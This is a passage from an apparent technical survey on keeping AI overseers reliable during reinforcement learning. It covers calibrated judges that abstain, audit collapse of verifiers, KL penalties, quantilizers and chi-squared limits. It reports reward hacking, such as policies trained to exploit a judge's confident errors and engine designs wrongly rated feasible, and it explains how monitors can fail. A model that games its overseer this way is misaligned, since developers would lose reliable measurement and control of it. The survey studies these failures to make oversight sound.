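| MT-Bench | Qwen 7B | 26.9% | 24.6% | 9.7% |
| MT-Bench | Llama 70B | 24.5% | 54.3% | 9.8% |
| RewardBench | Qwen 7B | 24.3% | 59.4% | 9.9% |
| RewardBench | Llama 70B | 13.4% | 93.5% | 9.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Qwen 7B | 24.9% | 43.0% | 9.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Llama 70B | 19.8% | 58.3% | 9.9% |

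A 32-billion-parameter judge accepted the highest share of cases, 98.3% on RewardBench. Calibration made a large difference. Without it, when the smallest judge accepted every MT-Bench verdict with a raw confidence of at least 90%, a quarter of them were wrong. Judges accepted far fewer cases under stricter targets. At a tolerance of 5%, the smallest judge accepted only 1.8% of MT-Bench cases, and the 70-billion-parameter judge accepted 7.2%.

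A judge's confidence becomes less informative when it has to pick the best of many responses, as in best-of-N selection. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, measured how often a stricter confidence threshold lowered agreement with people. For a 72-billion-parameter judge of summaries, this happened in 14% of comparisons between thresholds with five candidates and in 34% with twenty. If confidence carried no information, the figure would be 50%. When the judge first made a shortlist likely to contain the best response and then chose from it, the figure was at most 8% in each stage. The errors of the two stages combine, so a 90% guarantee for each gives 81% overall, assuming that the shortlist is at least as reliable on the cases where the judge is confident.

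### Escalating the cases a judge declines

When a judge abstains, the case can go to a stronger one. Jung and colleagues built a chain of increasingly strong judges, each with its own threshold for abstaining. On Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85% agreement with people, the chain judged 63% of cases and abstained on the rest. The two cheaper models, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, judged more than four-fifths of the accepted cases, and GPT-4 judged the others. When GPT-4 judged every case by itself, it agreed with people only 78% of the time. Compared with one GPT-4 verdict per case, the chain cost about a third less when each judge ran once, but nearly three times as much when each judge simulated five annotators.

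In a training run with a million comparisons, a 63% acceptance rate would leave about 370,000 for people to label or developers to discard. Discarding them would tilt the training data towards easy cases. In the Chatbot Arena data, human raters agreed with one another less often on the cases the judges declined (82%) than on those they accepted (90%).

Sometimes a judge is uncertain only because it lacks a fact. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested judges on whether answers to factual questions were correct. An uncertain judge received the top three results of a web search and tried again, and a second threshold applied to the new verdict. If it was still uncertain, it abstained. Those cases were meant for human review, which the experiment did not include. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several pages, an 8-billion-parameter judge with a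 tolerance of 20% accepted 5% of cases without search and 74% with it. About 18% of the verdicts accepted with search were wrong. On easier trivia questions, with a tolerance of 10%, it accepted 63% of cases and was wrong on 8% of those. At a tolerance of 5%, no judge accepted more than 21% of cases on any dataset.

On HotpotQA, the same judge accepted 74% of cases when an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the answers, but only 47% when a stronger 70-billion-parameter model did, even after recalibration. A competence region measured on one model's outputs can therefore be much too large for another's.

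Another language model produced the labels in these main results by comparing each answer with a reference answer, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those labels. The proof assumes a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the procedure searches for the best pair, and 1,000 calibration cases can give up to a million pairs. Badshah and colleagues offer a conservative correction that divides the permitted chance of failure by the number of pairs. With a million pairs and a tolerance of 10%, the smallest error-free sample that can pass rises from 29 accepted cases to 160.

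### Policies trained against the judge

All of these guarantees assume that new cases are *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, meaning that if the two groups were shuffled together, nothing about a case would indicate which group it came from. This assumption holds for independent draws from one fixed source, but not for the outputs of a policy that has trained against the judge.

Suppose that the judge is confidently wrong about one unusual kind of answer, which makes up 0.2% of the cases it accepts. A calibration sample of 300 accepted cases has a 55% chance of containing no such answer, in which case the developer would certify an error rate of at most 1%. If training then makes this kind of answer half of the accepted cases, the error rate rises to at least 50%, and the threshold does not block these answers because the judge is confident about them. Abstention can even encourage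 them, because if only accepted outputs earn reward, training favors answers the judge is confident about, whether or not the judge is right.

The published tests cover milder changes. Jung and colleagues calibrated on comparisons between some chatbots and tested on comparisons between others, and still met their targets in over 90% of runs. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the judges still met their targets after three months, during which many of the web search results had changed. Neither test included a model trained to score well with the judge, and SCOPE says that strategic behaviour by models could weaken its guarantee. New labels on the trained policy's own outputs would restore the guarantee until further training changed the policy.

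### What a cap on the probability ratio preserves

Part of the guarantee still holds if developers limit how much more likely any output can be under the policy than under the reference distribution. If that limit is a factor of β for every prompt, and the mix of prompts stays the same, then no event can become more than β times as likely, including the event that the judge accepts a wrong verdict.

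For example, if the judge accepted 60% of the reference cases and at most 1% of those verdicts were wrong, accepted errors made up at most 0.6% of all reference cases. With β = 5, they make up at most 3% of the policy's cases. At most 5% of the accepted verdicts are then wrong if the judge still accepts 60% of cases, and at most 10% if it accepts 30%. When the judge compares two responses from the policy, the ratios multiply, so a cap of 5 on each response allows errors to become 25 times as common. This argument uses the same change of measure as the coverage bound, but a cap on the largest ratio is stricter than a limit on the average ratio.

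In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) calculate the cap from the tolerance. Their method needs a safe policy, whose violation rate is already acceptable, and a sample of its outputs labelled for violations. A violation could be an error by the overseer. For each candidate cap β, the method limits the new policy's probability for every output to β times the safe policy's, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. It estimates the capped policy's violation rate by weighting each labelled output by the ratio of its probability under the capped policy to its probability under the safe policy. The search starts with a small β and stops before the estimate exceeds the tolerance.

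As a precaution, the estimate includes one imaginary output that is a violation and has the largest possible weight, so a larger maximum weight raises the estimate. For example, a sample of 1,000 outputs has weights that add up to about 1,000 on average. If none of those outputs is a violation, an imaginary violation with a weight of 50 raises the estimate from zero to about 50/1,050, or nearly 5%. With a tolerance of 5%, even a sample with no violations would not justify weights much above 50.

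Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected violation rate is at most the tolerance plus a term for how sensitive the chosen cap is to any single calibration case. If replacing one case changes the cap by 2% on average, a tolerance of 5% guarantees an expected violation rate of at most 6.9%. This guarantee is an average over prompts and calibration samples, so it does not apply to any particular answer, and it no longer holds if users start asking different questions. The exact weights require too much computation, so the experiments used approximations.

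In one of those experiments, a small language model designed sequences for a synthetic version of a protein-engineering problem. Without a cap, over 80% of its sequences soon broke the problem's rules, while a cap kept the violation rate close to the chosen tolerance. The capped policy slightly outperformed the uncapped one only at tolerances above 60%, which would be far too loose for most uses of an overseer.

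### Tasks with no known right answer

Every measurement so far relies on trusted labels, but many tasks, such as judging a research plan or a long policy analysis, have no answer key. The procedure in "Trust or Escalate" can still be applied to these tasks because it needs just human preferences, but it then guarantees only agreement with the majority of raters. If most raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a judge that shares their preference will pass calibration.

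*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) adapts sandwiching to a task without an answer key. A user without software expertise wants a model to write the requirements document for a product, but cannot fully specify the goal or reliably check the result. An expert who took no part in the writing then assesses how well the document reflects what the user wanted. The expert's opinion is a reasonable standard only where experts exist and can recognise good work.

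Some errors can be detected without labels. A judge that prefers response A in one order and response B in the other must be wrong at least once, unless the two are equally good. Such checks give only a minimum error rate, because a judge can be consistent and wrong.

Bowman and colleagues hope that sandwiching will eventually produce oversight techniques reliable enough to use without experts. The evidence for such a technique would be first-attempt success on many tasks that experts can check. Relying on that evidence for tasks no expert can check assumes that the two sets of tasks are alike in the ways that affect whether the technique works. This resembles the exchangeability assumption, but here developers have no labels to test it with.

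## Why those measurements go out of date as the policy improves

Where trusted labels are available, developers can keep their measurements current by labeling fresh outputs from the current policy and using those labels to retest or retrain the overseer. The competence region then moves with the policy, so the policy no longer has to stay close to its starting point. This is the usual remedy for drift, and it often works. But when an overseer checks only one of several requirements, testing it on fresh outputs can understate how well it does its job, and retraining it on those outputs can make it worse.

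### Collecting new labels in rounds

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of high-scoring responses in the training data. They therefore trained the best policy they could and had crowdworkers compare its responses. They added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models and policies on the combined data, and repeated the process roughly every week. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, they collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once.

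To rule out more data as the explanation for the benefit, they trained two policies on datasets of equal size. One dataset held about 44,000 comparisons of responses from early models. The other was an even mixture of early responses, responses chosen by best-of-N selection, and responses from the retrained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Responses also became harder for the overseer to compare as the policy improved. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between early responses, but on only 67% of comparisons between responses from the retrained policies.

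In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds in a simulation, with a large reward model in place of human raters. Overoptimization tended to shrink each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Reward models trained on the comparisons from every round gave far better results than those trained only on the latest round's.

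Restarting each round from the original policy was the safe choice, although it limited how much the policy could gain from earlier rounds. Policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization. The policies had only 410 million parameters, so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger ones.

### Updating the overseer during training

Human labelling is slow compared with training, and several systems from 2026 update the overseer within a single run. *CoRe* (2026), for example, continually refits a reward model on a video generator's current samples.

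*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, which gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numerical representations it computes while processing a response. After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and treats the higher-scoring one as preferred. It then trains a small part of the reward model on these pairs, with an extra term that spreads the scores apart. The rest stays frozen, so the update takes little compute.

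With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, R2M raised the length-corrected win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%. The reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. Those comparisons did not come from the trained policy, so the gain in accuracy does not show that the reward model's region of competence had moved with the policy's outputs.

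R2M's training pairs come from the reward model's own scores, which is a weakness if those scores are wrong. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that self-generated rewards often fail to produce a reliable evaluator without outside human preferences. One of R2M's comparisons, on a summarisation task, also suggests caution. Ordinary training reached a win rate of 75.3%. Updating the reward model's scoring layer on its own rankings, without the hidden states, lowered this to 66.9%, while the full method raised it to 81.6%.

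EvoRS changes the rules for scoring instead of a reward model's parameters. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRS*, represent the overseer as a network of steps. Some steps have an AI judge apply written criteria, by giving a score, working through a checklist or deducting points for flaws. Other steps combine the results into one reward. Every five training steps, the system goes through the following cycle:

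1. An AI agent examines recent outputs and the score from each step, and looks for a fault such as an exploited criterion or scores that have bunched together.
2. If it finds one, it proposes several revised scoring networks.
3. The system runs the current network and the proposals on the same recent outputs.
4. It adopts the proposal that best corrects the fault while leaving sound rewards intact, or keeps the current network if none does.

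EvoRS raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's score on a roleplay benchmark, averaged across three AI judges, from 60.9 to 65.7. Four methods with fixed or partly adaptive criteria all finished below 60.9. EvoRS had a much smaller advantage on a writing benchmark, where it scored 57.0 and the best alternative scored 56.5. Under EvoRS, the rate of known reward-hacking patterns in writing fell from 7.7% to 6.5%, while it rose above 10% under every other method.

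Li and colleagues also trained a policy from the start with EvoRS's final scoring network. That policy scored 60.6 on roleplay, slightly below the untrained policy. The final network evidently suited the outputs of a late-stage policy but not those of an early one.

### How a perfect verifier can fail its test

A developer who retests an overseer on fresh outputs still has to interpret the result. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) describes a common kind of test that gives worse results because the policy has improved.

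Suppose a policy answers school math problems. An answer succeeds only if its final result is in a box, as the instructions require (condition F), and is correct (condition M). A *verifier*, here an overseer responsible for one condition, checks only F. The developers test the verifier on the policy's latest answers, but their labels record only whether each answer succeeded overall.

They summarise the test by the verifier's *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means that every success outranks every failure, while random scores would give 0.5.

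Let q be the share of failures that already satisfy F, which here means boxed answers with wrong results. A randomly chosen failure lacks a box with probability 1 − q. The chance that a success outranks such a failure is the verifier's *own-failure score*, because these are the failures it should catch. With probability q, the failure is a boxed wrong answer. The chance that a success outranks one of these is the *other-failure score*. Weighting each score by how often its case occurs gives

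AUC = (1 − q) × own-failure score + q × other-failure score

A perfect verifier of F gives 1 to every boxed answer and 0 to every other answer. Every success outranks every unboxed answer, so its own-failure score is 1. Successes and boxed wrong answers all receive the same score, so every comparison between them is a tie and its other-failure score is ½. Therefore

AUC = (1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2

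As q rises from 0.16 to 0.96, the perfect verifier's AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.52, hardly better than chance, although the verifier still makes no mistakes about F.

These values of q come from an experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Cieślak and Łubiński trained a policy on preference pairs and measured a learned format verifier before and after training.

| | Before training | After training |
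|---|---|---|
| Answers in a box | 42% | 98% |
| Answers meeting both conditions | 30% | 65% |
| Share of failures that satisfy F (q) | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| Format verifier's AUC | 0.919 | 0.506 |
| Its own-failure score | 0.997 | 0.995 |

The verifier was still as good at catching unboxed answers, but the policy had almost stopped producing them. Cieślak and Łubiński call this *on-policy audit collapse*, which occurs when training eliminates failures of F faster than failures of M.

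Knowing q does not always narrow the range of possible own-failure scores. If the AUC is 0.92 and q is 0.16, the own-failure score must be at least 0.90, because the boxed wrong answers can contribute at most 0.16 to the total. But if the AUC is 0.51 and q is 0.96, the own-failure score could be anything from 0 to 1. The AUC does not restrict the own-failure score at all once q is at least as large as both the AUC and 1 minus the AUC.

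A low AUC does not show that the verifier is sound, either. In an engine-design task, Cieślak and Łubiński let a generator produce designs outside the normal limits. The verifier rated them feasible with a probability of 0.9999, but only 1.8% were. This was reward hacking, and it produced the same low AUC as a harmless change in the mix of failures.

### Audit inversion

The same test can also rank a worse verifier above a better one. The other-failure score rises if a verifier of F picks up information about M, such as signs that a boxed result is wrong. That information doesn't help it verify F, but it accounts for more of the AUC as q grows.

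Suppose a second verifier has a lower own-failure score than the first but a higher other-failure score. Subtracting one AUC from the other shows that the second verifier comes out ahead whenever q exceeds

q* = loss on own failures / (loss on own failures + gain on other failures)

In the engine-design task, F meant that a design was feasible and M that its mass was on target. A learned feasibility verifier had an own-failure score of 0.966, which is 0.034 below perfect, and an other-failure score of 0.519, which is 0.019 above the perfect verifier's ½. The crossing point is therefore q = 0.034/0.053, or about 0.64, and above it the learned verifier should score higher than the perfect one. The actual q was 0.97, and the learned verifier did score higher in the test, with 0.532 against 0.515.

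Cieślak and Łubiński prove that the predictor with the highest possible AUC in such a test is one that predicts overall success. But in the engine-design task, best-of-N selection with a single classifier of overall success captured 49–60% of the available improvement, while selection with separate verifiers of feasibility and mass captured 90–94%. Part of that gap may arise because the mass verifier learned how far each design was from its target, not just whether it passed.

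Inversion requires a competing verifier with a higher other-failure score. It did not occur on GSM8K, where the learned format verifier's other-failure score was 0.489, below the perfect verifier's ½. The perfect verifier therefore stayed ahead at every q.

A clearer case came from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people had labelled for emotion. F was the absence of annoyance, M was the absence of gratitude, and q was 0.52. The annoyance verifier had an AUC of 0.679 against the annoyance labels but only 0.442 against overall success. It tended to rate grateful comments, which fail on M, as even less annoyed than ordinary ones, so it ranked most of these failures above the successes. Adding a gratitude detector's score to the verifier's lowered the AUC against the annoyance labels to 0.570 but raised the AUC against overall success to 0.681, so developers choosing by overall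 success would have picked the version that was worse at detecting annoyance.

This example shows that inversion can happen with natural text, but not how often. The verifier was a simple word-counting model, and no policy was being trained. Cieślak and Łubiński had also made an earlier choice, disapproval, which produced no clear difference between the two verifiers. They chose gratitude after scanning the other emotions.

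### How retraining damages a good verifier

A developer who sees a verifier's AUC fall will probably retrain it on the latest outputs. This can do harm in two ways.

Labels that record overall success are the wrong labels for F, because the verifier learns to score a boxed wrong answer as a failure even though it satisfies F. Once the policy has mastered F, nearly all its remaining failures are boxed wrong answers, so retraining on these labels turns the verifier into a detector of M.

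Correct labels for F remove that conflict, but if the policy almost never fails F, nearly every output has the same label and the data no longer determine how the verifier should score a failing output. Retraining can then change those scores without penalty. Any resulting errors stay hidden until a new prompt, a new policy or further training brings such failures back.

Cieślak and Łubiński tested both problems on programs that detect heartbeats in electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings. Small Llama and Phi language models chose the programs' settings. A program passed F if it was valid and stayed within a device's limits on delay, processing and memory, and it passed M if it found heartbeats accurately. The original verifiers of F were almost perfect. After training, the Llama policies produced no failures of F in any usable test pool, and the Phi policies produced none in 64–72% of pools.

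The experiment retrained two types of verifier, a small neural network and a set of decision trees, on the trained policies' outputs. The table gives their AUC for F itself, measured on outputs from the original policies, which still failed F often.

| Retraining data | Llama, network | Llama, trees | Phi, network | Phi, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
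| New outputs, overall-success labels | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.908 | 0.519 |
| New outputs, correct F labels | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| New and original outputs, correct F labels | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The wrong labels did damage in all four settings, while missing failures did serious damage in only one. On outputs from Gemma, a language model not used in the retraining, the wrong labels lowered the AUC by 0.29 to 0.51.

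The damage also affected which programs the system selected. When the verifier screened candidates for best-of-16 selection, retraining on overall success increased violations of the device limits by 1 to 6 percentage points and reduced successes by 2 to 6 points. Even the AUC against overall success, the test result that would have prompted retraining, rose in only two settings and fell in the other two, contrary to a prediction that Cieślak and Łubiński had recorded in advance.

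They also calculated that an automatic rule to retrain the verifier whenever its AUC against overall success drops by 0.05 would have triggered retraining in all four settings, although every verifier was still sound. This retraining would have lowered the average AUC for F from 1.000 to 0.719. A rule based on a direct test of F, using outputs from the original policies, would never have triggered retraining.

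These results come from one benchmark with small verifiers, where condition F is a fixed calculation about a device. A verifier the size of a language model might forget either less or more when developers retrain it on outputs with few failures.

### Keeping old failures in the data

The fix is to keep examples of each kind of failure in both the test data and the retraining data. In the ECG experiment, adding one output from the original policy for every new one prevented the damage in every setting.

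The added examples have to include the missing failures. With eight annoyed comments in its training data, the GoEmotions verifier had a direct AUC of 0.545. Adding 80 random comments, of which four or five on average were annoyed, raised it to 0.550. Adding 80 annoyed comments raised it to 0.606, and using all 303 available raised it to 0.679.

Stored failures also reduce the labelling needed for testing. A developer who labels 100 failures from the current policy will find only about four failures of F if q is 0.96, and has a 37% chance of finding none if q is 0.99. With stored failures, the developer can measure the own-failure score directly. If the testing software reports only an AUC against overall success, the developer can build two test sets with different known values of q and solve the mixture equation for the two unknown scores. On the ECG data, using q values of 0.2 and 0.8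 recovered the own-failure score to within about 0.02.

Old failures cannot replace new labels, because a policy can start to fail F in new ways. In one check, a verifier's own-failure score was 0.965 on familiar data but 0.821 on data from a different distribution. Old examples test whether the verifier has kept its earlier competence, but fresh ones are needed to test whether it can judge what the policy does now. Bai and colleagues mixed old and new comparisons, which provides both. This may be part of why keeping every round's data worked best for Wolf and colleagues.

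### Where the problem does not arise

Audit collapse misleads developers only when the verifier checks one part of the task, the test compares its scores on the current policy's outputs with overall success, and developers use the result to choose, stop training or retrain the verifier. A reward model for overall quality is not affected, because it is meant to predict overall success. A verifier that checks one condition is also safe if developers test it against labels for that condition, on data that still include outputs that fail the condition.

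Cieślak and Łubiński do not claim that any existing system meets all three conditions, but the ingredients are common in training that grades outputs on a list of separate criteria. They cite measurements from one such system in which 17–26% of the criteria were already saturated under the current policy. EvoRS could also lack examples of failures, since it compares scoring networks on recent outputs. If the policy has stopped making some mistake, those outputs may not include it, and the comparison would then not show that a revised network can no longer catch it.

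## Limiting distance from a trusted policy

Developers can keep an overseer's measured error relevant by holding the policy close to a trusted reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The methods differ mainly in how much they let the probability of a high-scoring output rise.

### The KL penalty

The standard method subtracts a penalty for distance, so that training maximises

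average score − β × KL divergence of the policy from the reference

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Lambert's textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback reports that, as of 2026, most implementations use this penalty. To estimate the divergence, the training software samples outputs from the current policy and averages the difference between the log probabilities that the policy and the reference assign to them.

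The objective has an exact solution. Since a score equals β times the logarithm of exp(score/β), the whole expression is −β times the policy's average of

log [policy's probability / (reference probability × exp(score/β))]

Apart from a constant, this average is the KL divergence between the policy and a distribution proportional to the denominator. It is smallest when the two match, so the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to

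reference probability × exp(score/β)

The best policy therefore raises the probability of an output that scores 1, relative to one that scores 0, by a factor of exp(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Suppose the overseer wrongly gives a score of 1 to an output with a reference probability of one in a million, and 0 to everything else. With β = 0.1, the best policy produces the bad output about 2% of the time.

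Nobody can calculate the right β without knowing where the overseer goes wrong, so developers usually train at several values and compare the results on a separate evaluation. Even then, a fixed β may not work. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with a fixed β in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. The penalty stopped mattering once the model found a high-scoring strategy, and any penalty strong enough to prevent that kept the model from learning at all. The researchers switched to a KL budget, a hard limit on the total divergence over a conversation, and raised it gradually during training.

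Apart from guarding against the overseer's errors, the penalty can also help limit forgetting. Lambert cites experiments in which the KL divergence between the original and trained models tracked how much the trained model had forgotten of earlier tasks, with a squared correlation of 0.96.

### Early stopping

A cruder option is to train without a penalty and stop once the policy has moved a set distance, or once an independent evaluation stops improving. In 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but not the gold score. It was no better than stopping sooner, although they warned that this could depend on the training settings.

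In best-of-N selection, the choice of N plays the same role. Huang and colleagues bound the shortfall from a good policy by a sum of two terms. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and with scores between 0 and 1, it is

C/N + √(N × e²)

where C is the good policy's coverage and e the overseer's root-mean-square error. The C/N term reflects the risk that the sample contains no good output, and the other term reflects the overseer's mistakes. With C = 4 and e = 0.05, the sum is about 0.64 for 8 samples, 0.41 for 32 and 0.82 for 256. The best N depends on C and e for the particular prompt, which developers rarely know, so a single N for all prompts will be too small for some and too large for others.

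### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, a rule that limits how much each output's probability can rise above its probability under the trusted policy. It ranks the trusted policy's possible outputs by score, keeps the top fraction q, and samples from those in proportion to their probabilities under that policy.

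A quantilizer makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted policy, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times the trusted policy's. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the factor as 10 for q = 0.1 and 100 for q = 0.01. For q = 0.02 the factor is 50, so if the trusted policy causes an accident once in 10,000 actions, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 200. The bound holds however wrong the scores are, and developers don't need to know which actions are dangerous.

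One way to apply the rule to a language model is to sample 100 outputs and pick one of the two best at random. Each sample has at most a one-in-two chance of being picked, so any given output becomes at most 50 times as likely as in a single draw. Best-of-N always picks the single best of N samples, so it can make an output up to N times as likely.

Keeping a policy close to a trusted one also limits how much it can improve. A quantilizer with q = 0.02 does about as well as a random pick from the trusted policy's top 2%. If the trusted policy would produce a good solution once in a million attempts, q has to be close to one in a million for the quantilizer to find it reliably, and the bound on expected harm is then about a million times the trusted policy's expected harm.

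The factor of 1/q also compounds over repeated decisions. Suppose a disaster requires five particular actions in a row, each with a 1% chance under the trusted policy. The trusted policy completes the sequence once in ten billion attempts. A quantilizer that chooses each action separately with q = 0.02 can raise each chance to 50%, which makes the disaster happen about 3% of the time. Applying the rule to whole plans keeps the total factor at 50, but the overseer must then score whole plans. MIRI acknowledges the weakness in repeated settings and adds that the method's safety depends on which distribution developers choose to trust.

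The guarantee also depends on the direction of the overseer's errors. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers an overseer that may overrate actions but never underrates them. If it overrates the trusted policy's actions by k on average, a quantilizer's true reward is at least its average score minus k/q, and no other strategy with the same cap has a better guarantee. If the overseer can both overrate and underrate actions without limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee, because large underratings can cancel large overratings and leave k small.

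Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for how far it leaned forward. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations beat ordinary reinforcement learning on all three tasks, because the reinforcement learners exploited the flawed rewards. Only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 on the hopping task clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied only to one of those two, a pinball game. The quantilizers learned from a finite set of demonstrations (380 for pinball), so they only approximated the distribution that the theorem describes.

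### Chi-squared regularization

Replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence in the penalty changes the solution from an exponential to a straight line. The best policy gives each output the probability

reference probability × max(0, (score − λ)/β)

where λ is a threshold that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Outputs scoring below λ disappear, and those above it gain in proportion to their margin. When scores run from 0 to 1, no output can become more than 1 + 1/β times as likely. With β = 0.1 that is a factor of 11, so the overrated output with a reference probability of one in a million rises to about one in 90,000, compared with 2% under the KL penalty.

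The five-output example from Wahi shows the effect of each rule when the overseer's top scores are wrong. Output *c* is best, but the overseer prefers *d* and *e*. The table shows each rule at the setting that produces the highest true reward.

| Rule | Best setting | Probability of *c* | Probability of *d* or *e* | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | β = 0.17 | 55% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Best-of-N | N = 8 | 55% | 28% | 0.68 |
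| Chi-squared penalty | β = 0.075 | 74% | 26% | 0.76 |
| Quantilizer | q = 0.2 | 80% | 20% | 0.79 |

The quantilizer does best because it ignores differences in score within the top fraction, where this overseer is wrong. If the overseer ranked its top outputs correctly, ignoring those differences would be a disadvantage. All four rules always choose *e*, which has a true reward of 0.10, if their settings are extreme enough.

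Huang and colleagues turn the chi-squared rule into a selection method, InferenceTimePessimism, that needs no training. The name refers to pessimism, the practice of treating an output as worse than its score when there is little evidence that the score is right. It works as follows:

1. Draw N outputs from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over the sample is 1. That quantity is each output's weight.
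3. Divide (highest possible score − λ) by β to get the largest possible weight, M.
4. Go through a set of N outputs in order, accepting each with probability weight/M, and return the first one accepted.
5. If none passes, return one further draw from the reference policy.

For four outputs that score 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, with β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.55, which eliminates the lower two. The other two have weights of 0.5 and 3.5, so the method is seven times as likely to accept the output that scored 0.9 as the one that scored 0.6. Under the KL rule with the same β, it would be 20 times as likely.

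Here β controls how far the policy moves. N controls only how closely the sample approximates the ideal distribution, so drawing more samples cannot push performance below a floor that β determines. The required N is roughly 1/β, whereas simulating the KL rule the same way can take exp(1/β) samples. The best β for the guarantee is e/√C, so developers still have to tune it, but unlike N it does not have to balance safety against the size of the search.

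Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K as N grew, using a weak reward model, OASST. Best-of-N showed the usual overoptimization, while InferenceTimePessimism kept gaining accuracy and its score levelled off. The next table shows the change in accuracy relative to a single draw for the small model Phi-3-Mini, with up to 8,192 samples and four reward models, and margins of error of about one percentage point.

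| Reward model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism prevented the loss with the weakest overseer, but the result was barely better than a single draw. It made little difference with the two best overseers. The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for each case but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N. They suspect that tasks with only right and wrong answers suit best-of-N unusually well, and they expect a larger gap between the two methods where graders also check the reasoning.

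### Adapting the rule to each prompt

A linear rule gives up gains when the overseer's highest scores are right. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) adjust the rule for each prompt. They call the exponential rule optimistic and the linear one pessimistic, and argue that the better choice depends on how many outputs score near the maximum. A strong preference for high scores is needed to pick out such outputs when they are very rare, but it adds risk for little gain when they are common.

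Hsu and colleagues measure how often outputs score near the maximum with a number κ, defined so that the chance of scoring within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). When κ is 0.2, one output in 100,000 scores within 0.1 of the maximum. When κ is 2, about one in three does. They call a large κ a heavy tail, but here the phrase means that many scores lie close to a fixed maximum, not that errors are unbounded in the way that can make a KL limit ineffective.

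For each prompt, the method estimates κ from the highest-scoring outputs in the sample, about √N of them. It converts κ into a number α between 1 and 2, and then chooses an output at random with weights of

[1 + (α − 1) × score/λ]^(1/(α − 1))

where λ now sets the strength of the penalty, as β did above. The formula approaches the exponential rule as α approaches 1 and becomes linear at α = 2. With λ = 0.1, an output that scores 1 has about 22,000 times the weight of one that scores 0 when α is close to 1, 36 times when α is 1.5, and 11 times when α is 2.

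Hsu and colleagues compared the approaches on GSM8K and two harder question sets, with up to 1,024 samples. Optimistic methods typically peaked and then declined, while InferenceTimePessimism levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than InferenceTimePessimism without the later decline. The estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than 50 samples, and the conversion from κ to α is a rule of thumb. More fundamentally, κ describes the overseer's scores but doesn't measure its errors, so two prompts with identical scores get identical treatment, even if the top answers are excellent for one and exploits for the other.

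### Moving the reference during training

Every method described so far keeps the policy near a fixed reference, which limits how much it can learn. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, let the reference follow the policy. They applied this to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and to two related methods, IPO and KTO. In a *soft* update, the reference's parameters move part of the way towards the policy's after every step. In a *hard* update, the current policy replaces the reference at fixed intervals.

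With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, hard updates to the reference raised DPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.2% to 27.7%. Soft updates raised IPO's from 14.4% to 29.5%, while KTO gained about two points at best. In a separate test on dialogue, fixed and moving references gave similar quality close to the starting policy. Further away, quality peaked higher with a moving reference and fell later. Results also depend heavily on how fast the reference moves. On a summarisation task, a model trained with soft updates that moved the reference 60% of the way each step won 47% of comparisons with ordinary DPO and lost 41%. At 80%, it won 19% and lost 75%.

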